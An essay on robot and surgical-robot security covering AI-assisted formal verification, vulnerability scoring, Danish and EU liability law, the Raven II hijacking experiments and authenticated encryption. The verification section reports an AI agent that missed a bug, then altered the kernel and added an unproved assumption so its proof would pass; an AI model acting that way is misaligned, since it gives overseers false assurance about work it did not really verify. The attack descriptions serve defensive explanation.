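The first proof of seL4's C code took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code, according to Heiser. At that rate, a similar proof for the HACMS quadcopter's 80,000 lines would take about 100 person-years. It would probably take even more work, because the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, according to Heiser, although dividing the software into modules can help. The HACMS researchers reduced the effort by fully verifying only the parts that protected everything else and proving simpler properties of the other code.

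AI has since greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify xv6, a kernel that universities use for teaching. At 6,657 lines of code, it is a little smaller than the first verified version of seL4. The project took 102 days, including the time to develop the method, and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof. If both had worked on it every day, that would be about seven person-months, compared with 11 person-years for seL4.

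The comparison is rough. The seL4 team had to work out how to verify a kernel at all, and later proved confidentiality, which the xv6 proof does not cover. But xv6 was not designed to be easy to verify, and it runs on several processor cores at once, which seL4's proofs do not yet handle.

The xv6 proof found 10 bugs in the kernel and one in the official processor model that the proof relied on. Developers had missed one of the kernel bugs because they had tested xv6 only on an emulator, a program that imitates the hardware. The emulator turned on a setting that real hardware leaves off by default. A proof about a model can therefore also reveal where software depends on behavior that the real hardware doesn't provide.

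When Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed the kernel's code, an agent could repair all the proofs within several hours. Fast repair may matter more for robots than the cost of the first proof, because a manufacturer that regularly updates its software would otherwise have to delay updates or lose the proofs' guarantee.

The agents still needed a lot of help. They were good at writing proofs but poor at deciding how to organise them, and the instructions they were given totalled about three times the length of the paper. One agent missed a bug, then altered the kernel and added an unproved assumption to get around it. In another case, a theorem about recovering from a power failure was worthless because it assumed that the computer always restarted with a fresh disk. A proof checker will accept a valid proof of a worthless theorem, so a person still has to check that the theorem is useful.

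Other work in 2026 also suggests that verification is taking less effort. The system in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4, where an earlier AI system had proved only 88 of 1,077. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directed AI agents to design a chip with machine-checked proofs over a few weeks of evenings and weekends. It argues that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not by itself made them easier to trust. That seems right for robots, since somebody still has to state precisely what "safe" means for a moving arm.

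### Machines already in use

Robots and industrial plant may stay in use for decades, and their owners cannot simply replace all the software. Fisher and colleagues propose a "cyber-retrofit", in which engineers put the old software in an isolated compartment and build verified software around it. They compare this to raising a building and giving it earthquake-resistant foundations. The Little Bird is good evidence that the approach can work on an existing design. Congress also took an interest in the results and told the Department of Defense to study the methods developed under HACMS, as Fisher notes in *Formal Methods at Scale*.

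A retrofit can still require new hardware. The HACMS researchers replaced the quadcopter's processor with a slightly more powerful one during the first six months. Swapping a processor is easy on a small drone, but in a factory or a hospital it could mean stopping the machine and getting it approved again. A retrofit also leaves the flaws in the old software and mainly protects the rest of the machine from them.

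The need for expertise is another obstacle. seL4 comes without device drivers, file storage or networking, and Heiser says that most successful projects have involved its creators or several graduates of their university. Ready-made systems built on seL4 are starting to make it easier to use. The carmaker NIO has used seL4 in mass-produced electric cars since 2024, so a manufacturer can afford it in at least some new products.

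### Forgivable and unforgivable flaws

In January 2025 the NCSC proposed a way to decide which flaws developers should have prevented. The NCSC's *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities* takes the idea of an "unforgivable" vulnerability from a 2007 paper by Steve Christey of MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE catalogue. The NCSC started with MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous kinds of software weakness and identified 11 general measures that prevent them. It scored each measure from 1 (easy or cheap) to 3 (hard or expensive) on cost, on how widely developers know about it, and on technical feasibility. A total of 3 or 4 counts as easy, 5 or 6 as medium, and 7 to 9 as hard. Five of the measures show the range:

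| Measure | Cost | Knowledge | Feasibility | Total | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking inputs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Easy |
| Removing unneeded features | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | Medium |
| Using trusted libraries or frameworks | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | Medium |
| Secure architecture and design | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 | Hard |
| Choosing a safer programming language | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 | Hard |

To assess a flaw, an analyst identifies the measures that would have dealt with it and looks up their scores. If any measure is scored as easy, the flaw counts as unforgivable.

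The NCSC's worked example is an SQL injection, in which a program inserts a user's text into a database command and an attacker types text that changes the command. The vendor used a safer library to build the command and removed a function, both of which the NCSC rates as medium difficulty. The vendor also made the program clear some variables before using them, which the NCSC treats as checking inputs and rates as easy. The NCSC therefore calls the flaw unforgivable, even though it was difficult to find. But the agency doesn't show that clearing the variables would have stopped the attack without the other two changes, so the example doesn't establish that the flaw was easy to prevent.

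The method gives odd results for robots. One of the 25 weaknesses is missing authentication for a critical function, which would cover a robot that obeys anyone. The NCSC lists only two measures against it, trusted libraries (medium) and secure architecture (hard), so the flaw counts as forgivable. The method also rates two closely related memory errors differently. Writing outside the reserved space is unforgivable because checking inputs can prevent it, but using memory after releasing it is forgivable because the only listed measure is a safer programming language. The NCSC says its scores assume that developers adopt a measure from the start, yet it gives the safer language the worst feasibility score partly because converting old code takes a long time.

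The NCSC's method classifies flaws by how easily a developer could have prevented them, so a "forgivable" flaw may still be avoidable. Even a defence that takes real effort may be reasonable to expect when a failure could injure someone. The HACMS researchers made their quadcopter reject unauthenticated commands within 16 months, as part of a much larger rewrite. The NCSC suggests that a later version of its method could account for a product's use and a flaw's severity. That would make it harder to excuse a surgical robot that accepts unauthenticated commands.

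## The view that a manufacturer cannot prevent hijacking over a network it does not own

Ludvigsen and Nagaraja think a manufacturer can build suitable defences against most adversarial failures, though this is difficult in a cyber-physical system. They make an exception for hijacking, because a surgical robot receives its commands over a network that the manufacturer cannot perfectly control. The exception comes from a legal argument about who should pay when a hacked robot injures a patient in Denmark. But engineers who favour checks on the control channel single out hijacking as a failure that existing defences can prevent.

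### The patient's case against the manufacturer

In 1960 two Danish hospital patients won a case against the manufacturer of the oxygen machines that had injured them, establishing that patients can sue a medical device's manufacturer directly. Under the Danish Product Liability Act the manufacturer's liability is strict, so the patient does not have to show that anyone was careless. The patient has to prove that they were injured, that the robot was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. A product is defective if it is less safe than a person is entitled to expect.

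Evidence is the patient's main difficulty, because the manufacturer has the design documents and the hospital has the log files. Danish courts sometimes accept an indirect link instead of direct proof. In a 1939 case, cattle died within a week of eating a company's black treacle. A vet could not prove that the treacle had killed them, but they had been healthy before, and the cattle that ate none of it survived. The Supreme Court found that nothing else could have killed them. In 2003 a rose grower lost a similar case about peat. The roses stopped growing crookedly after a change of peat, but an expert testified that the old peat was fit for use. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja expect a patient to do better than the rose grower, because a robot's defences can become inadequate without regular maintenance, while it is hard to believe that a familiar product has suddenly become defective.

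Under the state-of-the-art or development-risk defence, a manufacturer can avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The defence is hard to use because it depends on what the whole industry knew, not just the manufacturer. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja argue that even a zero-day attack would not qualify, because everybody knows that such attacks can occur. They would reserve the defence for extraordinary cases, such as future attacks with quantum computers.

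This argument moves rather quickly from "somebody will find a flaw" to "the manufacturer could have found this flaw", and the defence is about the particular defect. But a German case about an exploding mineral water bottle supports this reading. In 1995 the Federal Court of Justice held that the producer could not use the defence because it knew that reused bottles might have fine cracks, even if it had no way of detecting the crack in that bottle. A robot manufacturer likewise knows that its software probably contains flaws it has missed. AI systems that find flaws cheaply make the defence even harder to use, since a court could ask whether a tool the industry already had would have found the particular flaw.

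### The plea of systemic damage

The manufacturer can also plead "systemic damage", the defence that worked for the tobacco company. The danger must be both known to the public and unavoidable, and even then the judges may decide not to apply the test. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja think the plea would usually fail because the public does not know that an attacker could hijack a surgical robot.

Whether a danger is unavoidable depends on what the scientific and technical community thinks. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja think the patient's reply, that some failures are easier to prevent than others, works for commands altered inside the robot and for poisoned feedback, but it may not work for hijacking. They say the hospital, or a contractor that maintains its network, is responsible for the network that carries the commands. They call hijacking the hardest of the six failures to defend against and conclude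 that it is the only one a court could consider unavoidable.

Danish law still contains the rule behind the plea. According to Chambers' *Product Liability & Safety 2026* (2026), a guide written by practising lawyers, damage from an unavoidable risk of using a product does not count as a defect, even if the product fails to comply with regulations. The guide's examples are tobacco and products commonly known to cause allergic reactions.

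A manufacturer could print a warning about hijacking in every manual. That would weaken its state-of-the-art defence, because a company that has warned customers about a danger cannot easily claim that nobody could have discovered it. The warning would also do little for the patient, who is under anaesthetic and has no control over the network.

### If the patient has to prove carelessness

A patient can also sue under Denmark's older, general rules on compensation, which require proof that the manufacturer's carelessness caused the injury. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja think patients could often prove carelessness. Danish courts expect more of professionals, and in 2010 a court held a ventilation installer liable for a fire because the installer knew about the defect that caused it. By analogy, a manufacturer that knows attackers can manipulate or hijack its robot must do everything it can to reduce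 the danger.

The causal link is harder to prove. In a 2011 case, a crew sued their employer after Somali pirates captured their ship. The captain had not posted extra lookouts in dangerous waters or taught the crew to use the alarms. The court agreed that this was careless, but the crew lost because the pirates would have taken the ship anyway. A robot manufacturer could similarly argue that a hijacker would have succeeded whatever the manufacturer had done. To make that argument, it would have to reveal its defences, and the patient's experts could then look for weaknesses in them.

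The comparison with the pirates fits some attacks better than others. If an attacker jams the link, the surgeon loses contact however carefully the manufacturer has designed the robot, although a better design might still stop the arm safely. If the robot obeys forged commands because it never checks who sent them, the manufacturer could have prevented the hijacking by adding that check. The comparison fits poorly here because the crew's alarms could not have kept the pirates off the ship.

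The manufacturer might also blame some other cause. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja think that general statements about "new techniques" are too vague for this, because everyone who works in security accepts that techniques develop. The manufacturer might be able to blame a known flaw in an operating system it bought from another company, though they doubt that it can disclaim responsibility for software it chose to put in its own robot. It has a better chance of blaming a hospital that broke the rules on network security. If breaking those rules caused the attack or made it much more likely, the patient could lose the case against the manufacturer and have to start a new one against the hospital.

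The manufacturer may be able to plead force majeure, which excuses a party in highly unusual circumstances, for attacks by states and terrorists. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja give malware like Stuxnet as an example. They add that the plea would fail for a terrorist attack that was simple and easily preventable. The same limit should apply to simple attacks by states.

### Compensation without blame

Most patients would have no reason to go to court over this, because Denmark has a public compensation scheme for injured patients that is free to apply to. A patient qualifies if a failure of technical equipment most likely caused the injury, and does not have to name a culprit or prove that there was an attack. The authority that runs the scheme collects the evidence itself, and the regions that run the hospitals pay the compensation. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja consider this the safest and quickest route,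 and recommend it to other countries that use surgical robots.

The scheme is good for patients, but as Ludvigsen and Nagaraja describe it, the manufacturer pays nothing. A company that left out a check therefore has no financial reason to add it unless a regulator or the hospitals that buy its robots insist. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja also warn that the scheme might stop covering adversarial failures if these became common. The scheme does not establish who could have prevented the hijacking, which still matters for preventing future ones.

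### Protecting messages on a network that nobody trusts

The argument for the exception is that hijacking happens through the control channel and the manufacturer does not control the network that carries this channel, so the manufacturer cannot prevent hijacking. This conclusion follows only if a party must control a network to prevent attacks that come over it.

Ludvigsen and Nagaraja do not apply this assumption consistently, since they expect the security measures in the Medical Device Regulation to prevent hijacking. This is not a flat contradiction, because a duty to use good security does not guarantee that the security will work. But if the security that the law already requires would normally stop a hijacking, the technical community is unlikely to call hijacking unavoidable.

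Computer scientists had rejected the assumption decades earlier. In a 1984 paper, Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark made what they called the end-to-end argument, that some functions can be carried out completely and correctly only by the programs at the two ends of a connection, because only those programs have information about what the communication is for. The network can help, but usually only by improving performance.

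Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. The disk, memory, copying software or network may damage the file. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these risks, so the receiving program would still have to check the whole file. It can calculate a checksum, a short number that depends on the file's contents, and compare it with one that the sender stored with the original. If the numbers differ, the computers try again, so the network doesn't have to be perfect.

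The paper also describes a case at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which programmers relied on the network instead. The network checked each packet on every hop between gateways, the machines that joined its parts. One gateway developed a fault that swapped two bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data internally. The checks between gateways could not catch this because the damage happened inside the gateway. Some of the source code for an operating system passed through the faulty gateway repeatedly, and its owners had to compare the damaged files with old printed listings by hand.

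Saltzer, Reed and Clark apply the same reasoning to security. If the network encrypts the data, its users have to trust it with the keys, the data is exposed between the network and the program that uses it, and the program still has to check that each message is authentic. The endpoints need a cryptographic check based on a secret that the attacker does not have, because an attacker could change a message and calculate a new simple checksum to match.

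A surgical robot suits this approach well because its manufacturer usually supplies both the console and the robot, and so designs both ends of the control channel even though it does not own the network between them. The manufacturer can have the console mark each command in a way that nothing else can, and have the robot discard any command without a valid mark. An attacker who controls every cable and router in between can see that messages are passing but cannot make the robot accept a forged one.

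Ludvigsen and Nagaraja write that the law can reasonably expect a manufacturer to secure the robot, but not to fully control its communication channels. That standard is fair, but it supports the conclusion that a manufacturer can prevent hijacking by forged commands. The robot's own software accepts or rejects each command, so checking commands is part of securing the robot.

Their exception is much stronger for availability. The endpoints in the file example recover from damage by trying again, which works only if the network eventually delivers a good copy. No program at either end can force a message through a cut cable or a jammed radio link. Trying again also takes time. Saltzer, Reed and Clark point out that in a live telephone conversation, waiting for lost packets to be resent would do more harm than a brief gap, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a word. A surgeon's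 movements are at least as urgent, and a movement that reaches the robot late may be worse than one that never arrives. The manufacturer can decide how the robot behaves when messages stop, but only the network's operators can keep them arriving.

Ownership of the network therefore matters much more for availability than for integrity. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's list uses "hijacking" for both, which makes the exception look broader than it is. Their narrower claim in one passage, that there are "situations" in which only the network's administrator could have prevented the attack, is true of a blocked link.

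A defender of the exception could answer that the hospital also controls the endpoints once the robot is in use. Its staff decide who may log in to the console, protect the secret keys, and are responsible for installing updates. An attacker who takes over the console through the hospital's network can send commands that the robot accepts as genuine. This is a serious objection, but it applies only to break-ins to the console, which a manufacturer can also make harder. It does not justify selling a robot that accepts commands from any machine on the network.

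### Dividing the work between manufacturer and hospital

The Medical Device Regulation gives a manufacturer some influence over a network it does not own. Annex I, Section 17.4 requires manufacturers to set out the minimum hardware, network characteristics and security measures, including protection against unauthorised access, that the software needs to run as intended. For example, a manufacturer can specify that the robot needs a separate network with a certain maximum delay. If a hospital then connects the robot to the visitors' Wi-Fi, it has ignored a written condition and is easier to blame.

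Ludvigsen and Nagaraja point out that because the manufacturer sets the minimum itself, it can set one too low to prevent more complicated attacks. It could also demand a perfectly secure network, leaving the hospital responsible for everything. Section 18.8 of the same annex limits that tactic by requiring the device itself to protect, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop it working as intended.

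Hospitals of a certain size have their own duties under the NIS 2 Directive, the European Union's law on the security of important networks. They must manage the risks to their networks and report serious incidents. The directive replaced the one that Ludvigsen and Nagaraja discuss, and Denmark's version took effect in July 2025. A patient whose surgeon lost contact with the robot because the hospital had neglected its network may therefore have a better claim against the hospital than Ludvigsen and Nagaraja could describe in 2022.

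Danish courts have also held the owners of electricity networks liable. Chambers reports two High Court judgments from 2024 about electricity that reached customers at too high a voltage and damaged their property. The distribution companies counted as producers of the electricity because they changed its voltage on the way, and they were liable for its condition at the point where their network met the customer's property. A telephone company's position is different because it normally passes packets on without changing their contents. But the cases show that Danish courts consider what a network's owner does to the thing it delivers, not just who made it.

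In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published non-binding guidance that recommends manufacturers treat hospital networks as hostile. They should assume that an attacker controls the network and can alter, drop and replay packets. The manufacturer's lack of control over the network is the starting point for the design in this guidance, whereas in the Danish argument it is an excuse.

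### Security rules for medical devices and other robots

Product-security law regulates a machine before anyone is hurt, and which law applies depends more on what the machine is for than on how an attacker could reach it. These are the main laws in the European Union and the United States as of December 2026:

| Law | Surgical robots | Factory robots | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | No | Since May 2021, with transitional periods until as late as the end of 2028 |
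| EU Cyber Resilience Act | No | Yes, if they can connect to a device or network | Reporting duties since September 2026, most others from December 2027 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Where its requirements are more specific | Yes | From 20 January 2027 |
| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Yes, if they can connect to the internet | No | Since March 2023 |

Section 17.2 of the Medical Device Regulation's Annex I requires manufacturers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of the product's life cycle and risk management, "including information security". It does not mention authentication or encryption. Ludvigsen and Nagaraja criticise the regulation for leaving so much to non-binding guidance, and for not requiring national regulators to employ security specialists. Their criticism is reasonable, but a general standard becomes stricter as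 the industry learns. Researchers hijacked a Raven II in 2015, so a manufacturer that now designs a robot with an unprotected control channel would struggle to call it state of the art.

The regulation's long transition delays this effect. Some devices with certificates under the older Medical Device Directive may stay on sale until the end of 2028 if they meet certain conditions. The older directive also requires state-of-the-art software, but the corresponding passage does not include the words "information security". In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision of the newer regulation, whose many changes would include stronger rules on cybersecurity.

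The Cyber Resilience Act is much more specific. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to protect transmitted data and commands against unauthorised changes, control access, for example by authentication, and protect the availability of a product's essential functions, including against denial-of-service attacks. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The Act excludes products covered by the Medical Device Regulation, because the legislators considered that medical devices already had their own rules. Surgical robots will therefore remain subject only to general information security requirements, without the explicit protection of commands required for new networked factory robots.

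This may matter less than it seems. Courts and regulators can readily use the duties in the Act to describe what competent manufacturers do, and a company that makes both kinds of robot would find it hard to explain why it protects only its car-welding robots.

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, requires manufacturers to design control systems that can withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazardous situation, where appropriate to the risks. Connecting another device to the machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard, and a wireless control link must not create one if it fails. These rules deal separately with the two kinds of hijacking. The manufacturer must make the machine resist interference and, where it cannot keep the link open, ensure that the machine remains safe without it.

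Section 524B requires anyone who applies to sell a connected medical device in the United States to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the device goes on sale, and a list of the device's software components. The applicant must also have processes that provide reasonable assurance that "the device and related systems are cybersecure". In later guidance, the FDA counts connections to hospital networks among the related systems. A manufacturer therefore has to consider what could reach the robot through a hospital's network, even though it does not own that network.

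### The new Product Liability Directive

Ludvigsen and Nagaraja analysed liability under a 1985 directive, written before most products contained software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product and replaces the older directive for products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Medicoindustrien's *Høringssvar vedr. høring over forslag til lov om produktansvar* (2026), the Danish medical-device industry's response to the draft product liability law, accepts that the new rules largely cover its members' devices and software.

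A product will be defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider the product's safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. This seems hard to reconcile with the Danish rule that an unavoidable risk is not a defect even when the product breaks regulations. A manufacturer may still be able to argue that people are not entitled to expect protection from a danger that nobody can prevent. But that argument should fail if its robot lacks a protection that the law requires.

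Under the new directive, if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the third party's act does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. gdpr.blog.hu (2024) gives the example of a hacker who exploits a vulnerability in a product. Once the patient has shown that the robot was defective, the manufacturer can therefore no longer avoid liability by blaming the hacker or a hospital with poor network security, though it may still be able to recover some of the money from them afterwards. Without a defect, the manufacturer is not liable under the directive just because somebody attacked its robot.

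The directive's treatment of networks comes close to the distinction between integrity and availability. According to its explanatory recitals, internet access is not part of the product, because the manufacturer does not control it and could not reasonably be held liable for its shortcomings. This part of Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's exception is sound. Under the recitals, however, a product that depends on internet access may be defective if it becomes unsafe when the connection fails. A manufacturer could therefore be liable for a robot arm that kept moving after the connection failed, though it would not be liable for the failure itself.

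Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could often avoid liability for a defect that arose after it had put the product into circulation, but the new rules remove that defence if the defect comes from software or a missing security update within its control. This change largely adopts Ludvigsen and Nagaraja's argument that a manufacturer that maintains a robot's software cannot rely on the date of sale to avoid liability. If the manufacturer offers an update and the hospital does not install it, the recitals treat that failure as outside the manufacturer's control.

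Manufacturers can still use the state-of-the-art defence, but the relevant knowledge now includes whatever the industry learns while the product remains within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer would therefore have to keep up with new attacks for as long as it can send updates to a robot. Countries may also remove the defence. *Transposition Time Updates*, an overview by the law firm CMS, reports that Denmark and Sweden plan to keep it. Finland has never had it and wants to continue without it. The Finnish working group found no clear evidence that the defence helps innovation, and argued that it would leave some people without compensation for the most unexpected kinds of damage.

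The Danish bill should also make it easier for patients to prove their case. Mikkelsen, Petri and Bak (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, explain that a court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, or if the product does not meet the applicable safety requirements, the court will presume the product is defective. In technically complex cases, the court may also find a defect or a causal link without full proof. A patient who can show that the robot accepted unauthenticated commands, contrary to the security requirements of the Medical Device Regulation, might not need the reasoning from the cattle case. The manufacturer could still try to rebut the presumption.

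The new directive narrows the use of the 2022 argument. The manufacturer of a hijacked robot can still say that the hospital's network failed and that the robot responded as safely as possible, but it will find it much harder to blame somebody else's network for the fact that the robot accepted an attacker's commands.

Denmark had not made the change early. Its Ministry of Justice published a draft Act on 9 January 2026, to take effect on 9 December, and the Prime Minister's Office (Statsministeriet) had scheduled the bill for early March, but Chambers still described it as a draft in June. Sweden is set to miss the deadline. Its parliamentary committee on civil affairs backed a new Act in November that would take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). If a country is late, an injured patient cannot rely on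 the directive itself against a private company, although the courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

The 1985 rules will still apply to robots that were already on the market, unless a later change is so substantial that the law treats the robot as a new product. Claims under the current Danish Act expire after ten years, so a Danish court could still have to decide in the 2030s whether the hijacking of a surgical robot counts as systemic damage.

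## Whether authenticating commands prevents hijacking

A manufacturer that supplies both the console and the robot can make the robot check who sent each command before it moves. Whether this prevents a hijacking depends on how the hijacking works. The 2015 study of the Raven II by Bonaci and colleagues describes several hijackings in detail.

### The 2015 experiments on the Raven II

The researchers connected the surgeon's console to the robot through a network hub and attached a third computer to the same network to act as the attacker. Twenty engineering students aged 19 to 28 used the robot to move three rubber blocks from the left side of a pegboard to the right, in a shortened version of a standard exercise for surgeons. Earlier research had found that surgeons and other people do about equally well on such simple tasks after enough practice.

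Bonaci and colleagues divided attacks into three classes: interfering with the surgeon's commands on their way to the robot, altering the feedback the robot sends back, and making the robot ignore the surgeon. They reported no experiment with altered feedback, so their results cover only the first and third classes.

The simplest attacks required no knowledge of what the packets meant. When the attacker's computer randomly dropped 55% of the packets, the robot still worked, but grasping a block became difficult. At 90%, the robot was almost unusable for small, precise movements. Dropping packets in groups was more disruptive. When the computer dropped 100 at a time, about a tenth of a second's worth, the robot was generally operable with up to 20% loss, but its movements were jerky.

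In another test, the attacker's computer added a random delay to every command and every feedback message. The paper gives the time in seconds that three of the students needed to finish the task:

| Delay in milliseconds | Student A | Student B | Student C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 33 | 65 | 46 |
| Normally distributed, 100 | 100 | 100 | 137 | 112 |
| Normally distributed, 0–200 | 118 | 72 | 292 | 161 |
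| Uniform, 100–500 | 361 | 154 | 350 | 288 |
| Uniform, 400–600 | 248 | 620 | 261 | 376 |
| Normally distributed, 100–250 | 520 | 87 | 555 | 387 |
| Uniform, 300–700 | 632 | 745 | 229 | 535 |

Bonaci and colleagues report that delay made the task take about five times as long on average. The times in the table suggest nearly seven times as long, with an average of 310 seconds across all delayed runs. Neither figure is precise with so few people. Student B took only 87 seconds under a delay with which the other two students took more than 500. Ten students also rated the difficulty of the tasks, and their ratings differed clearly between delay and no delay but not between kinds of delay.

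Random delay also makes the robot lose commands. The console sent about 1,000 packets a second, and the Raven II ignored any packet that arrived after one sent later. If each packet's delay is independent and uniform between 100 and 500 milliseconds, a packet that takes u milliseconds longer than the minimum has a probability of about exp(−u²/800) of arriving before all packets sent later. The average over u from 0 to 400 is about 6%, so the robot would discard about 94% of packets. Unless the researchers' software kept the packets in order, much of the slowdown may have come from lost commands rather than late ones.

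The attacker's computer could also rewrite commands as they passed through it. It changed the size and direction of movements, reversed the grasper, and in one version inverted all the arms' movements. Changing the grasper's state in a single packet could badly disrupt the task. Five students rated these attacks, and all but one seemed to notice them. They all finished the task and adjusted within about a second and a half, even to the full inversion, though that is a long time for a surgeon to lose control of a blade. When the computer mixed the attacks at random, the students dropped blocks, moved the arms outside the permitted area or set off the emergency stop.

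The takeover was easier than any of this because the attacker didn't have to sit between the surgeon and the robot. The Raven II accepted valid packets from any source. It used sequence numbers to keep commands in order but couldn't verify that a number came from the console. After listening to one genuine packet, the researchers could send commands that the robot treated as newer than the surgeon's, and from then on it ignored the surgeon's commands.

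The researchers also used the robot's emergency stop to make surgery impossible. The Raven II's software halts the whole robot if a command would move an arm too fast or into a forbidden area. One false packet could trigger the halt, and by sending it repeatedly the researchers stopped anyone from restarting the robot. The attack worked because the robot applied its safety limits to commands without checking who had sent them. Removing the emergency stop would endanger the patient, since it protects against mistakes by the surgeon or the software. A robot that checks the sender first can discard an outsider's dangerous command and keep running, while still halting for dangerous commands from the console.

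### Why encryption alone is not enough

Bonaci and colleagues called the vulnerability in the Raven II almost certainly an oversight, and easy to fix. They recommended encrypting and authenticating the data between the console and the robot, and they tested how much processing power and memory the encryption used. A computer with a 2.5 GHz processor, placed between the console and the robot, encrypted the packets with the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), using 128-, 192- and 256-bit keys. Processor load did not noticeably increase, and memory use rose by about 3,000 KB regardless of key length.

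This test shows that encryption uses few computing resources. A robot designer also needs to know how much delay it adds, but the paper reports only that the system stayed responsive and gives no measurement. The test covered only encryption, which does not by itself stop an attacker from changing a command.

In several common forms of encryption, the sender combines the message with a secret stream of bits that looks random. Let P be the command, K the secret stream and C the encrypted command. Then

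C = P ⊕ K,

where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The robot recovers the command by combining C with K again. Now suppose an attacker flips some of the bits in C, and let D mark the positions of those bits. The robot then calculates

(C ⊕ D) ⊕ K = P ⊕ D,

which is the original command with the same bits flipped. If one of them tells the grasper to open or close, the attacker has reversed the instruction without learning the key or reading the command.

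Bonaci and colleagues suggest that a checksum would have prevented changes to the commands, but an attacker who changes a command can recalculate its checksum. Encrypting the checksum may not help. WEP, the first security standard for Wi-Fi, encrypted each message together with an ordinary checksum. In 2001, Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner showed that an attacker could change an encrypted message and adjust its checksum to match without knowing the key.

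### How authenticated encryption works

Authenticated encryption hides a message and also reveals any change to it. A robot could use it as follows:

1. The console and the robot share a secret key, which nobody else has.
2. For each command, the console takes the next number from a counter. It never uses the same number twice with the same key.
3. The console encrypts the command using the key and the number.
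4. It then calculates a tag, a short string of bits that depends on the key, the number and every bit of the encrypted command.
5. It sends the number, the encrypted command and the tag.
6. The robot calculates the tag for itself. If the result differs from the tag it received, it discards the packet.
7. The robot compares the number with those it has already accepted. If the number is old, the packet is a replay, and the robot discards it.
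8. The robot decrypts the command, checks it against its safety limits and moves.

Anyone on the network can copy a packet, but only someone with the key can calculate the right tag for a new or altered one. An attacker who flips the grasper's bit, or changes the number on an old packet to make it look new, would also have to produce the matching tag.

The robot must verify a packet's tag before recording its sequence number as accepted. Otherwise an attacker could send an invalid packet with a very high number, and the robot would reject the surgeon's later commands as old. The Raven II had this weakness because it compared sequence numbers but had no tag to authenticate them.

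The rule against using a number twice is just as important. With AES-GCM, a widely used form of authenticated encryption, sending two different messages under the same key and number can let an attacker forge tags. A console that restarts its counter at zero after a power cut would break the rule. Designers usually avoid this by having the console and robot agree on a new key at the start of every session. They also use a separate key for each direction, so that an attacker cannot send the robot's own messages back to it as commands.

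The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standardised AES-GCM in 2007, eight years before Bonaci and colleagues published their study in 2015. The Raven II's designers could therefore have used this defence, but they were building a research robot and had other priorities.

### The chance of guessing a tag

An attacker without the key can still guess. A tag of t bits has 2^t possible values, so a random guess succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2^t. An attacker who sends r forged packets a second needs 2^t / r seconds on average. At 1,000 packets a second, the rate at which the Raven II's console sent commands, the average times are:

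| Tag length | Average time to one accepted forgery |
|---|---|
| 32 bits | 50 days |
| 48 bits | 8,900 years |
| 64 bits | 585 million years |
| 128 bits | About 10^28 years |

An attacker can guess only as fast as the link can carry the guesses and the robot can check them, so a faster computer doesn't help. The robot can also count the packets that fail the check and warn its operator long before a guess is likely to succeed.

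The 48-bit tag is less secure than it looks if an attacker has many targets. With 10,000 drones under constant attack at this rate, one of them would accept a forged packet about every eleven months. A forged packet would control a surgical robot's movement for only a thousandth of a second, and the safety limits could keep that movement small, but a single packet might switch off a drone's motors. Lengthening the tag to 128 bits adds only ten bytes per packet, so there is little reason to accept the risk in a new design unless the radio link is very slow.

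### Protection in use

Robot builders can use existing software to authenticate commands. Many of them already use the Robot Operating System (ROS), a set of free software libraries that carry messages between a robot's programs. Boone and Afghah (2025) explain in *Securing Swarms* that the designers of ROS did not build security into the first version, and that all communication depended on one central program, which created a single point of failure. The second version, ROS 2, normally sends its messages through the Data Distribution Service (DDS), an industrial standard with a security specification called DDS-Security. ROS 2 users need a set of tools called SROS2 to create keys and turn this protection on.

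With SROS2, the robot's owner or builder sets up a certificate authority, a trusted key that signs the programs' certificates. Each program, or group of programs, receives a certificate and a signed list of the kinds of message it may send or receive. A camera program, for example, can have permission to send pictures but not motor commands. When two programs meet, they exchange certificates, prove that they hold the matching private keys and agree on a shared secret. They use the secret to exchange keys for AES-GCM, which protects their messages.

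Drones often use a message format called MAVLink. Its second version has an option to sign messages with a 32-byte key that the drone shares with its ground station. The sender puts the key and the message through SHA-256, a standard function that reduces data to a short string, and attaches the first 48 bits of the result as the tag. A timestamp replaces the counter, and the drone rejects a message whose timestamp is no later than the last one on the same link. An eavesdropper cannot redirect the drone, but can see where it has been told to fly because signing does not hide the message.

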